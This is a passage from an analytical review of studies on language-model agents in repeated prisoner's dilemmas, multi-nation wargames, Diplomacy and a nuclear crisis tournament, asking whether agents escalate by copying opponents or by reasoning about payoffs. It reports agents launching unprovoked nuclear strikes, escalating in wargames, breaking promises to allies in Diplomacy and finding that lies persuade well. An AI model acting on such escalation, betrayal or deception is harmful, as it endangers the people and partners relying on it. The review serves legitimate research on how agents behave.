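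It is less clear whether the baseline attacks were good payoff reasoning. The prompt ranks the outcomes of a single period but doesn't specify whether payoffs add up across periods. If they do, then with the usual payoffs ten peaceful periods earn 30 points and an immediate attack earns at most 5. An agent that expected ten periods should hold back unless it was at least 96% sure that its opponent would attack immediately. Both models appealed to payoffs, but GPT-5 reasoned as if there were only one period, in which attacking would guarantee avoiding the worst payoff. Sonnet considered later periods too and argued that attacking would give up a series of second-best outcomes for a single best one.

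The timing of the wars casts doubt on Chupilkin's conclusion that messages reduced war by letting agents signal and reciprocate. As the paper describes the setup, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods. But 33 of the 34 wars in the condition with messages began in the first period, compared with 51 first-period wars in the baseline, so the reduction came before any agent had read a message. Perhaps agents held back because they expected to be able to coordinate later, or perhaps the mention of messages made the game seem friendlier. Messages had little left to prevent after the first period, since each condition had only one later war.

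The agents' private reasoning offers some evidence about their motives. Chupilkin used recurring phrases to sort the entries into four categories, leaving unclear ones in a fifth. In 50.8% of baseline entries, the agent argued for cooperating because the end of the game was unknown. Agents argued for attacking as a precaution in 27.9%, appealed to trust or signalling in 5.1%, and used backward induction in 1.2%. Adding a third agent raised the share arguing for precautionary attacks to 34.4%, making the end known raised backward induction to 27.3%, and allowing messages raised appeals to trust or signalling to 14.0%.

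These percentages are weak evidence of why agents attacked. Each agent wrote one entry per period, so a peaceful game produced 20 entries and a war in the first period produced two. The 28 peaceful baseline games therefore supplied about 84% of the baseline entries, and Sonnet, which never attacked in that condition, supplied about 60%. The prompt also lists the action before the reasoning in the required reply, so an agent that follows this order writes its explanation after its choice, although the model may have thought about the choice before answering. Chupilkin warns against treating the entries as a transparent view of the agents' thinking and against applying the results to real states.

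Because the first attack ended every game, the experiment cannot show how agents respond to one.

### How agents answer the last move

Early models did not simply copy defection either. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 was unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It mostly defected, especially after its partner had defected once, whereas a copier would have cooperated again as soon as its partner did. This is a history test because the partners differed while the payoffs stayed the same. It is the weaker form of the test because, with rounds remaining, a model reasoning about payoffs might also stop trusting a partner that had defected.

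Newer models vary more in how quickly they forgive. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the previous round in the prompt instead of having the models play it. The prompt gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, called the moves L and R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model replied 50 times to each of the four possible previous rounds. The table compares how often four of the models held back with how often an exact copier would.

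| Previous round | Exact copier | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both held back | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the partner attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the agent attacked | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| Both attacked | 0 | 50 | 21 | 0 | 28 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, played a strategy between Claude's and win-stay, lose-shift. After attacking a peaceful partner, it held back 27 times out of 50.

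None of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o is an exact copier, although all three behave like one in the first two rows. GPT-4o always attacked again after attacking a peaceful partner, and Claude always made peace after both sides attacked. Gemini attacked 58% of the time after a mutual attack and 98% of the time after attacking a peaceful partner, so its reaction slope was negative in rounds that followed its own attacks. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned 5 and changes one that earned 1.

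After an accidental attack, two agents playing Claude's strategy would take turns attacking, as two tit-for-tat players do. But the next accident would always restore peace, because even if it caused both to attack, both would hold back in the next round. If accidents were rare, the two would hold back in about three quarters of their moves, compared with half for two tit-for-tat players. Two agents playing GPT-4o's strategy would attack each other almost all the time.

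Pal and colleagues chose the history themselves, so their design meets the history test more cleanly than a live game does. It also works like a one-round replay, except that the models could not know that the previous round was invented and that they had no partner to influence.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected nearly 32,000 decisions from live games, in seven tournaments that mixed language models with programs playing ten standard strategies. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round and up to 20 past moves. It told the agents to maximize their total score. These are the rates of holding back when that chance was 10%:

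| Previous round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Both held back | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Only the partner attacked | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| Only the agent attacked | 33.3% | 20.2% |
| Both attacked | 8.9% | 8.3% |

An attack by the partner made an agent far more likely to attack next if the agent had held back. If it had attacked, the partner's move mattered much less, because both language models usually attacked again regardless. Their feuds therefore persisted partly because the agents repeated their own attacks. In terms of the earlier model, Gemini's slope was 0.96 after it held back and 0.12 after it attacked.

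These rates are harder to interpret than those of Pal and colleagues. An agent that has just attacked is more likely to have faced a hostile partner for several rounds, and that longer history may be why it attacks again. The tournaments therefore only partly meet the history test. Some of the programs, such as one that moves at random, ignore what the agent does and so resemble a replayed opponent, but the rates combine them with programs that react.

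### Changing what a move is worth

Pal and colleagues also ran the payoff test. Each side got 10 points if both held back and *x* points if both attacked. If only one side attacked, the attacker got 10 + *x* and the victim got 0. Attacking therefore gained a player *x* points in the current round, whatever the partner did. The researchers raised *x* from 0 to 10 while showing the models the same previous moves.

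Four of the five models became less cooperative as *x* rose. GPT-5 forgave readily when attacking gained little and almost always attacked when it gained a lot. Gemini and GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to strategies that never forgive. Llama became less willing to make peace after a mutual attack, though unevenly. Claude kept the same forgiving strategy until *x* reached 10, when it switched to tit-for-tat.

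Claude also kept the same strategy whatever the chance that the game would end after each round, even at 50%. Against this strategy, an opponent that always attacks alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, because Claude retaliates once and then makes peace. This averages 3 points a round, the same as peace, but the 5 comes first, so any chance of an early end makes constant attack better than peace. Llama didn't adjust to this chance either, while Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as it rose.

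Claude's insensitivity looks more like a fixed rule than copying, since Claude does not copy attacks after a mutual attack. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o attack almost always, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Adding "Think about fair outcomes" made all five models forgiving. Claude could evidently choose moves for their payoffs, but it did not do so by default.

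The last round gives the strongest evidence for something other than payoff reasoning. The researchers told the models they would play exactly ten rounds, against each other and against themselves. Attacking in the tenth round gains 2 points against a peaceful partner, with no risk of retaliation. Only GPT-5 attacked then. The other four models held back to the end, as would an agent that copies its partner or follows a norm of returning good for good. But this is evidence about mirroring peaceful moves, and an agent that copies restraint might not copy attacks in the same way.

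Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how likely the game was to end after each round and found a much larger difference between models. The table gives the share of moves in which each model held back.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Opponents also changed between tournaments, because successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out, so the histories were not constant. But when each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the average game lasts 1.3 rounds and about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. Gemini's collapse must therefore have happened mostly before it had seen an attack, so copying can't have been the main cause.

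GPT-4o mini cooperated more as the game became shorter, which neither copying nor payoff reasoning predicts. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance of ending, then justified cooperating by saying this "could foster trust". A payoff consideration mentioned in an explanation therefore may not have determined the move.

Two language models coded a tenth of the explanations and agreed that the agents discussed their opponents in about three quarters of them. But one coder accepted any remark of the form "since they have cooperated, I will", which an agent could write while only copying its opponent's last move. The coding therefore cannot show whether an agent was predicting its opponent or copying it.

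Comparing these results with Chupilkin's shows how much the setup matters. When GPT-5 knew the game would end after ten periods, all of its games went to war in Chupilkin's experiment, but it held back for nine rounds in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Chupilkin's game called the moves "attack" and "do nothing", gave no numerical payoffs, ended at the first attack and had the agents explain their choices. Any of these features could explain the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most game experiments have given models a scripted prompt without extra components for reasoning or tool use. Their results may therefore also underestimate how much agents with those components would calculate.

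Other studies suggest that incentives matter. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. In the first round of a repeated game, all but one of the models that Pal and colleagues tested always held back, and the exception, Gemini, did so 41 times out of 50. Neither situation offers an earlier move to copy, so the prospect of future rounds is a likely reason for the difference, though the models and prompts also differed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) identified models' strategies using classifiers trained on standard ones. Cooperation depended on incentives and gave way to defection towards the end of the game, but the language of the prompt sometimes had as large an effect as the choice of model.

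### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied the partner. Five small open models each played 30-round games against four programs, two generous and two extortionate. The prompt gave the number of rounds and told the agents to maximize their total score. The stronger extortionate program attacks in the first round. After that, it holds back 69% of the time if both sides held back in the previous round, 54% of the time if only it attacked, and never if the agent attacked. The stronger generous program holds back in the first round and sometimes holds back even after the agent attacks.

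Retaliating against the extortioner lowers an agent's long-run score. An agent that always holds back gets about 1.9 points per round, because the extortioner holds back in about 64% of rounds, while an agent that always attacks gets 1. Against the generous program, an agent gets 3 points per round by always holding back and about 2.2 by always attacking. A far-sighted payoff reasoner that had worked out both programs' rules would therefore hold back against both until near the end. A copier would soon end up in constant mutual attack with the extortioner.

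Of the three models trained to reason before answering, Qwen3-8B reacted most strongly to its partner's behavior. It held back 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and 93 points more often after mutual restraint than after an attack by the partner alone. Against extortionate partners, the reasoning models' average scores were close to those of constant mutual attack. This is closer to what copying or a norm of retaliation would produce than to what far-sighted reasoning about payoffs would, although to reason that way an agent would have had to infer the extortioner's rule within 30 rounds.

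In its written reasoning, Qwen often calculated the payoff of a single round, which suggests a different explanation. If the partner holds back with probability *p*, holding back earns 3*p* and attacking earns 4*p* + 1, so attacking is better for every *p*. Jung and colleagues conclude that such models neglect how their own moves shape the partner's later ones. This neglect may explain many of Qwen's attacks, but not why Qwen almost always held back after both sides had held back, since an agent that always followed the one-round calculation would never do so.

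The researchers then reminded the models that maximizing the payoff of one round may not produce the highest total. With the payoffs and partners unchanged, the gap between Qwen's treatment of generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Its cooperation with extortionate partners still collapsed. The reminder would not affect a model that only copied its partner's moves, so reasoning about payoffs seems to have influenced at least how Qwen played with generous partners.

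Not every model mirrored its partner. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which also reasons before answering, hardly distinguished between the partners. Llama-3.1-8B, which answers without reasoning first, held back 28 percentage points *more* often after an attack by the partner than after mutual restraint, and the reminder barely affected it.

The main experiment meets only the weaker form of the history test, because the programs respond to the agent and so its own moves help create the history it sees. A separate experiment in the same study comes closer to the strict form. The models played a single round against a stranger after seeing a short record of the stranger's past moves and a score that summarized it. Attacking earns more in a single round whatever the stranger's record, yet the reasoning models held back 53 percentage points more often against strangers with high scores than against those with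 low scores, and the other models 37 points more often.

In half of these trials, the researchers told the models that future opponents would see their choice, which gives a model that reasons about payoffs some reason to protect its reputation. But this raised cooperation by only 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the others, too little to explain the gaps. Much of each gap therefore seems to come from models matching their opponent's record, which should not affect the payoff. They could be copying, or following a norm of treating people as they have treated others. They may also have misjudged the payoffs.

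These studies come closest to the replay test when the opponent ignores the agent's moves. In *Nicer than Humans*, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random with different levels of hostility. The models tended not to attack first, and they mostly cooperated only when the opponent rarely attacked. Attacking every time gives the highest payoff against a random opponent, but these older models may not have recognized that their opponents were random. Their restraint towards peaceful opponents could therefore reflect copying, a norm or a mistaken attempt to keep the peace.

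The speed of an agent's reaction can also help separate copying from reasoning about payoffs. When *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* changed the partner's strategy in the middle of a game, the models adapted within a few rounds. An agent that simply copied the partner's last move would respond in the next round. A delay could mean that the agents were gathering evidence about the partner, but an agent that copied the most common of the partner's last few moves would also take longer to respond.

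### When the opponent is likely to choose the same move

In self-play, an agent that reasons about payoffs may have another reason to expect matching moves. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models appeared to treat copies of themselves differently, but their cooperation depended on whether they inferred that the other player's choices would correlate with their own. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with theirs as with a copy.

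Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability *c*, whatever the agent chooses. Holding back then earns 3*c* on average and attacking earns *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so holding back is better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider this correlation when its choice does not cause its opponent's. An agent that does consider it can hold back in a single round, without having seen any move to copy.

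This is closest to the payoff test because it changes what an agent can expect from each move without relying on a history of attacks, although it does so through beliefs about the opponent and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Cuhel and colleagues found that model families differed markedly in how they forgive and exploit partners in repeated games, and that some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. After calibrating their predictions for each model on only 5 to 10 scenarios, they could explain on average about half of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios. A small sample can therefore partly predict a model's choices, but it would not show whether another model copies, follows a norm or calculates.

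## Wargames and Diplomacy games with many players

In a wargame with eight nations, an agent has seven opponents to respond to instead of the one it would have in a two-player game, and it may punish one nation for what that nation did to another. The 14-day wargame by Rivera and colleagues, which started much of the discussion about escalating agents, has this eight-nation format. Each nation's daily score is the sum of the points for its moves.

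In each game, the same model controlled all eight nations. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. They started games from three scenarios. In the neutral scenario, nothing had happened yet. In the invasion scenario, Orange had just attacked Purple. In the cyberattack scenario, hackers with suspected links to Green's government had broken into systems at Blue's military bases. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario, 150 in total. Newer models have superseded all five, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

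### How far the agents escalated

The table shows the average daily score per nation in each scenario. The last two columns count the violent and nuclear moves that all eight nations made in an average neutral game.

| Model | Neutral | Invasion | Cyberattack | Violent moves | Nuclear moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
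| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama in the neutral scenario without making any violent moves. The daily score is a sum, so several mild moves can outweigh a rare attack. Forming an alliance or sharing intelligence counts as posturing and adds 4 points. Judging by the move counts, about 60% of GPT-4's neutral score came from posturing, after subtracting the points it lost for peaceful moves. Almost all of GPT-4-Base's score came from actual escalation, and more than half of it from nuclear strikes.

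Scores also changed over the two weeks:

| Model | Neutral, day 1 | Day 8 | Day 14 | Invasion, day 1 | Day 8 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.8 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 10.3 | 25.9 | 28.0 |

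Every model ended higher than it started in every scenario, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's neutral score rose by 156%. (The paper gives 256%, which is the final score as a percentage of the first.)

### Does smooth matching fit?

This analysis assumes that each agent responds to the others' average hostility with the same reaction slope every day. In the neutral scenario, all five models scored above zero on day 1, before any nation had seen another's move. Agents that only copied would have stayed at peace, because they had no hostile move to copy. The day 1 scores therefore measure the agents' own push, meaning hostility that isn't a reaction to others. That push could have come from the goals in the nations' descriptions, the models' training text or something else.

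Adding this push to a slope below 1 gives a rise that slows and levels off. GPT-3.5's scores fit this pattern well. With its day-1 score as the push and a slope of 0.55, the predicted scores are 22.4 on day 8 and 22.6 on day 14. The actual scores were 22.2 and 26.0, with a margin of error on day 14 from 21.3 to 30.7. But the same curve would appear if each nation ignored the others and carried over 55% of its own hostility from the day before.

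In the neutral scenario, the escalation scores of GPT-4, Claude and Llama were lower on day 14 than on day 8. A constant positive slope can't produce a fall from a peaceful start, but the falls are small enough to be noise, and Rivera and colleagues found no significant de-escalation for any model. These three models show no surge of attacks on the last day, although the agents had been told the game was about to end and nobody could have retaliated. This is weaker evidence than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the wargame had no stated payoffs and a last-day attack may not have gained anything.

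The invasion scenario is more informative because it starts at a high level of hostility. On day 1, the four models other than GPT-4-Base scored 4 to 5.5 points higher than in the neutral scenario. If their slope had been 1, as in exact copying, this gap would have lasted. By day 8 it had shrunk to less than a point for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, halved for Claude, and reversed for Llama. Most of these changes fit a slope well below 1, but Llama's gap had returned by day 14, which smooth matching doesn't explain.

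The nations did not copy the invasion itself either. An invasion scores 28 points, whereas the increase on day 1 amounted to about one extra act of posturing per nation. GPT-3.5's nations made 3.1 violent moves per game after the invasion, compared with 11.4 in the neutral scenario, and the share of moves that were violent fell significantly. Llama's violent moves increased from 6.0 to 10.9, but the margins of error overlap. This is a weak test of copying because the prompt described the invasion in prose and left it out of the list of past moves.

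In some games, the average escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, most often with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If nations were gradually matching one another, scores would rise over several days. One nuclear strike adds 60 points to a nation's score, and so 7.5 to the average of eight nations, but GPT-4 made no violent moves in the neutral scenario, so its jumps there had to come from milder moves. From an average of 10, a 50% jump takes 40 extra points across the eight nations, or ten extra acts of posturing, so several nations must have escalated on the same day.

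Chance may explain some jumps, since the models' replies were partly random. Nations may also have reacted together to the same event, or more strongly once a provocation passed some threshold, as in Pruitt and Nowak's S-shaped reaction function. The next day's score would help to distinguish these explanations. It should have stayed high if the other nations matched the harsh moves, but dropped back if one nation had acted by chance and nobody followed. The paper doesn't analyse this, but others could, since the researchers released their data.

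### An arms race, or eight nations arming

Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario. Rivera and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an arms race, but military capacity is a running total, so a nation that adds one unit a day gains 14 units over the game even if it ignores its neighbours. In an arms race, nations arm faster because others have armed, so the evidence would have to come from the daily rate of increase.

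Each increase in military capacity also cost a nation only 0.1% of its GDP, so there was almost none of the fatigue that restrains nations in Richardson's equations. Disarming would have improved a nation's political stability and reputation, but military capacity kept rising.

The paper prints the prompts from one GPT-4 game with the cyberattack opening, which show the first three days. Seven of the eight nations increased their military or cyber capacities on day 1, before any of them had seen another nation move. There were 11 such increases on day 1, 10 on day 2 and 14 on day 3, so the total didn't rise on day 2, after the nations learned that nearly all of them were arming. Blue and Green each made the same two increases every day. Orange made none on day 1 and then both on days 2 and 3, which looks more like matching, although Orange also had the most aggressive description.

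Across several models, Blue, Orange, Purple and Red made more of the most violent moves than Green, Pink and Yellow, though all eight nations read much the same record. If agents simply copied the harshest moves they saw, violence should have spread more evenly. Purple and Green have identical ratings for aggression and willingness to use force, but Purple borders the expansionist Orange, while Green is far from it. Purple may have been reacting to Orange's moves or to the statement on the first page of its prompt that relations between the two are at an all-time low.

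Rivera and colleagues also ran neutral games without the list of past moves, so the agents learned about earlier days from a narrator's summary. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models they tested. Removing messages between nations had no significant effect either. Agents evidently don't need the exact wording of earlier moves, or messages from rivals, to escalate. But they could still copy moves described in the summary, and ten games per version may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

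GPT-4-Base's prompt left out the list of past moves, which was too long to fit, but the model's score still more than doubled. Part of that rise could come from the game's setup. Three of the eight nations start without nuclear weapons, so a model that picks moves almost at random will make more nuclear strikes once those nations acquire them.

### What the agents wrote about deterrence

The explanations the researchers quote refer to deterrence and first strikes. After Orange invaded Purple, GPT-4, playing Green, wrote that it needed to secure its defences and that Blue's military strength could deter Orange. It built up its forces, allied with Blue, sought a trade agreement with Yellow and condemned Orange in a message. None of these actions mirrored the invasion, and only the message was directed at Orange.

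In another game, GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons but had not used them. Red's stated purpose was to "neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region". Red already had nuclear weapons, so matching Purple's move would have meant building more. The attack was two classes higher on the severity scale than that.

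A nuclear attack didn't always provoke another. When Blue struck Orange in one GPT-3.5 game, Red offered Orange an alliance and shared intelligence with it, while noting that it should protect its relationships with Orange's opponents. GPT-4-Base often gave little justification for its actions, explaining one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues warn that such explanations probably don't reveal why a model made its choice. These examples are also a few striking cases from 150 games, so they can't show how often agents reasoned about deterrence.

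### Aggression without a live opponent

A model's aggression is easier to interpret when its opponent can't respond. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts play a two-move wargame in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o separately simulated teams playing the same game. Each team advises the US president when a US aircraft carrier group meets many Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait in 2026.

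In the first move, the team recommends when US forces may fire and how they may use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of what the team recommended, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. China follows a randomly chosen script, either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo, and the team plans its second move. The team's first move doesn't affect China's response, so two models cannot escalate against each other. Any aggression must come from the team itself or from its reaction to the script.

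The script affected the choices of the experts and all three models, so they reacted to the other side. But a China that wants to escalate gives a team both more hostile text to copy and a different strategic problem to solve, so the design can't show which mattered.

The table shows how much each team kept to its own earlier behavior by giving the probability of aggressive actions in the second move, depending on what the team did in the first.

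| Players | After aggressive actions | After de-escalatory actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

Since China's behavior didn't depend on the first move, the difference can't be a response to Chinese retaliation. In a live game, an aggressive team would probably have met a more aggressive opponent, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the team's persistence for mirroring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also seem strongly inclined to escalate on their own, since they usually turned aggressive even after a de-escalatory first move (second column). The comparison with people is imprecise because there were only 48 expert teams.

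Some of the aggression developed within a team, without an opponent taking part. Lamparth and colleagues had each model write out a discussion among the team's members before choosing. The longer the discussion, the more aggressive the choices became. Longer discussions brought the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to those of the experts, but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasized disagreement. Each speaker's support for force may have made the next speaker more likely to support it, but the researchers did not test this. Describing all the members as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

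In the first move, all three models favoured the option "Hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did. This is a rule of reciprocity, and the models favoured it before any shots had been fired. Newer models have since replaced those in this study, as with the eight-nation wargame. The study also scripted China's moves, so measuring the effect of a live opponent would require running the same scenario twice, once with the script and once with a second model playing China.

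### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete against one another, each controlling a European power, and whoever captures a majority of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, largely in private, then write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit. Players need allies because an unsupported attack usually can't dislodge a defender, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

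Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. To study promises, they followed four models playing France for eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of its promises that each model broke.

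| Model | Defence (such as non-aggression pacts) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi 51.2%. Little of this gap comes from Kimi promising joint attacks almost twice as often as Gemini. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi would still have broken about 48%, mainly because it broke so many promises of defence and neutrality.

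Models broke promises of support and joint attack at high rates, but some of these failures were probably due to lack of skill rather than treachery. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Models also wrote many orders that the game rejected (6% to 14% in the main benchmark), and their support orders were often invalid. A player that promises support and then writes an invalid order lets its ally down unintentionally. Broken promises of defence and neutrality are a better sign of hostility, and models broke those promises much less often.

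Duffy and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other powers. Neighbours can attack each other, so France might have been retaliating. It might also have wanted its neighbours' supply centres, or had more chances to break its word to them, since a pact with a distant power is hard to violate.

The study does not measure retaliation, which would require comparing how often France broke its promises to players that had just betrayed it with how often it did so to players that had kept their word. Rates of 70% and 20% would indicate strong retaliation and rates of 45% for both would indicate none, but both patterns could produce the same average.

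Duffy and colleagues used a small emotion classifier to score how aggressive each model's messages were over 20 games. Qwen3 became more aggressive over time, Kimi started high and levelled off, and Gemini and Mistral Small stayed calm. For all except Mistral Small, messages were more aggressive when relationships between the powers were worse, with correlations of roughly −0.75 to −0.93. But relationships also tended to worsen as a model conquered more of the map, which could have made its messages harsher regardless of what the others wrote. The study does not measure whether models answered hostile messages in kind. Separating that from the effect of conquest would require pairing each message with the one it answers.

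Kimi dominated weak opponents with aggressive play but was much more restrained against stronger ones. The researchers suggest it was modelling its opponents. It may have calculated that aggression was riskier against a strong player, or it may have picked up the tone of opponents that wrote more calmly. Comparing its messages before and after each opponent's first message would be a first step in telling these explanations apart, since Kimi can't copy a tone it hasn't yet read.

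One result from the same study does suggest that models repeat moves to their own disadvantage. Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from earlier rounds influenced the models' new orders. When they removed the order history from the prompt of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, its orders succeeded more often. With the history in its prompt, the model may have been copying old orders that no longer suited the position, though the shorter prompt could also have made the task easier. The history included every power's orders, so we can't tell whether the model copied its rivals or itself.

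Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied the negotiation itself in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They used a language model to label messages with eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. In games between people, all eight correlated with gaining supply centres within the year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Language models' tactics differed from people's, and fine-tuning the models on human games made their tactics more similar.

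These eight labels can't show retaliation or hostile replies, because none of them is for threats, insults or accusations. Angry and friendly messages might both count as personal thoughts. Only the apology label refers to an earlier wrong, and it marks a message from the player who did the harm, not the victim's response. Li and colleagues prompted models with situations from human games, which works much like a replayed opponent. With an added label for hostility, the same method could test whether a model writes more hostile messages after receiving a hostile one.

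### Who is answering whom?

Even a study designed to measure retaliation would face problems that don't arise with two players. In Rivera and colleagues' wargame, each of the eight nations receives moves from the seven others at once, and those seven also receive moves from each other. That makes 56 possible directions of influence, but each nation can make only three moves a day besides sending messages. A nation that doesn't answer an attack may have used its moves to respond to another nation.

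Reactions that are weak between two nations can also cause runaway escalation in a larger group. Suppose every nation's hostility rises by 0.15 steps for each one-step rise by any other nation. Two such nations would settle only 18% above the hostility each would show without reacting to the other. With eight nations, each reacts to seven others, so the slopes add up to 1.05 and hostility grows without limit. A researcher who examined one pair at a time might dismiss these reactions as negligible.

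The average score doesn't show who responded to whom, and the response may come from a third nation. In the GPT-4 game that Rivera and colleagues print, Orange held a military exercise near Purple's border on day 1. The next day, Purple opened peace negotiations with Orange, while White defended Purple by publicly criticizing Orange, a move one class more severe than the exercise. If we looked only at Orange and Purple, we would conclude that Purple met hostility with conciliation, and we would miss White's response. In the average, White's criticism looks like ordinary escalation rather than a defense of Purple.

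Replies can also take more than a day. In the same game, Red opened peace negotiations with Pink on day 1, and Pink did the same with Red on day 3. An analysis that compared each move only with the previous day's moves would miss this exchange. One that allowed longer delays would find it, but would also find more chance matches, because seven other nations act every day.

Nations may match because they respond to the same event. Six of the eight increased their cyber capacities on day 1 of this game, right after reading about the alleged hacking of Blue's bases. They all chose at the same time, so none could have copied another. Running every nation on the same model adds to the similarity, since the model will often make the same choice from similar prompts. Researchers could use day 1 as a baseline for how often nations match without seeing each other's moves, and then check whether they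 match more often on later days. This would not remove the effect of later events that all the nations saw.

Every nation reads the narrator's summary, so the summary is itself a shared event. The researchers told the narrator, GPT-3.5, to be creative, to present its predictions as facts and not to repeat the list of moves. In the printed game, it mentioned only six of the 21 increases in military and cyber capacities from the first two days. It also wrote that "tensions remain high" between Purple and Orange. If all eight nations then became more hostile, they could have been reacting to the narrator's phrase instead of to anything Orange did.

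The narrator could also make one-sided moves look mutual. On day 1, Orange chose to form an alliance with Yellow, and the summary reported that the two had formed one, although Yellow had made no move towards Orange. On day 2, Yellow allied with Blue and Purple, both of which Orange distrusts. Anyone who looked for reciprocity in the summaries, rather than in the list of moves, would have mistaken Orange's offer for a mutual alliance.

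Researchers can avoid much of this by replaying a game from a fixed point. Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a game just before a possible escalation and rerunning it many times. Duffy and colleagues already do something similar in Diplomacy, replaying a single phase 30 to 120 times with about one-eightieth of the computation that whole games would need. In one such experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to win them over. Apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. All the other powers ran on Mistral Small, so other models may respond differently.

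To measure retaliation, researchers could stop a game after a player breaks a promise and rerun the next turn with two prompts that are identical except for whether that player kept its word. If betrayal raised the rate of attacks from 10% to 30%, about 60 reruns of each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. Any difference would be a reaction to that player's act, but it could still come from copying, a norm of retaliation or a calculation about whom to trust.

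## A two-player nuclear crisis tournament

Payne's nuclear-crisis tournament had only two players per game, so it is clear whom each agent was responding to, unlike in the eight-nation wargame or Diplomacy. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Payne had the agents explain themselves at every step, which produced about 780,000 words, and he published the code and full results.

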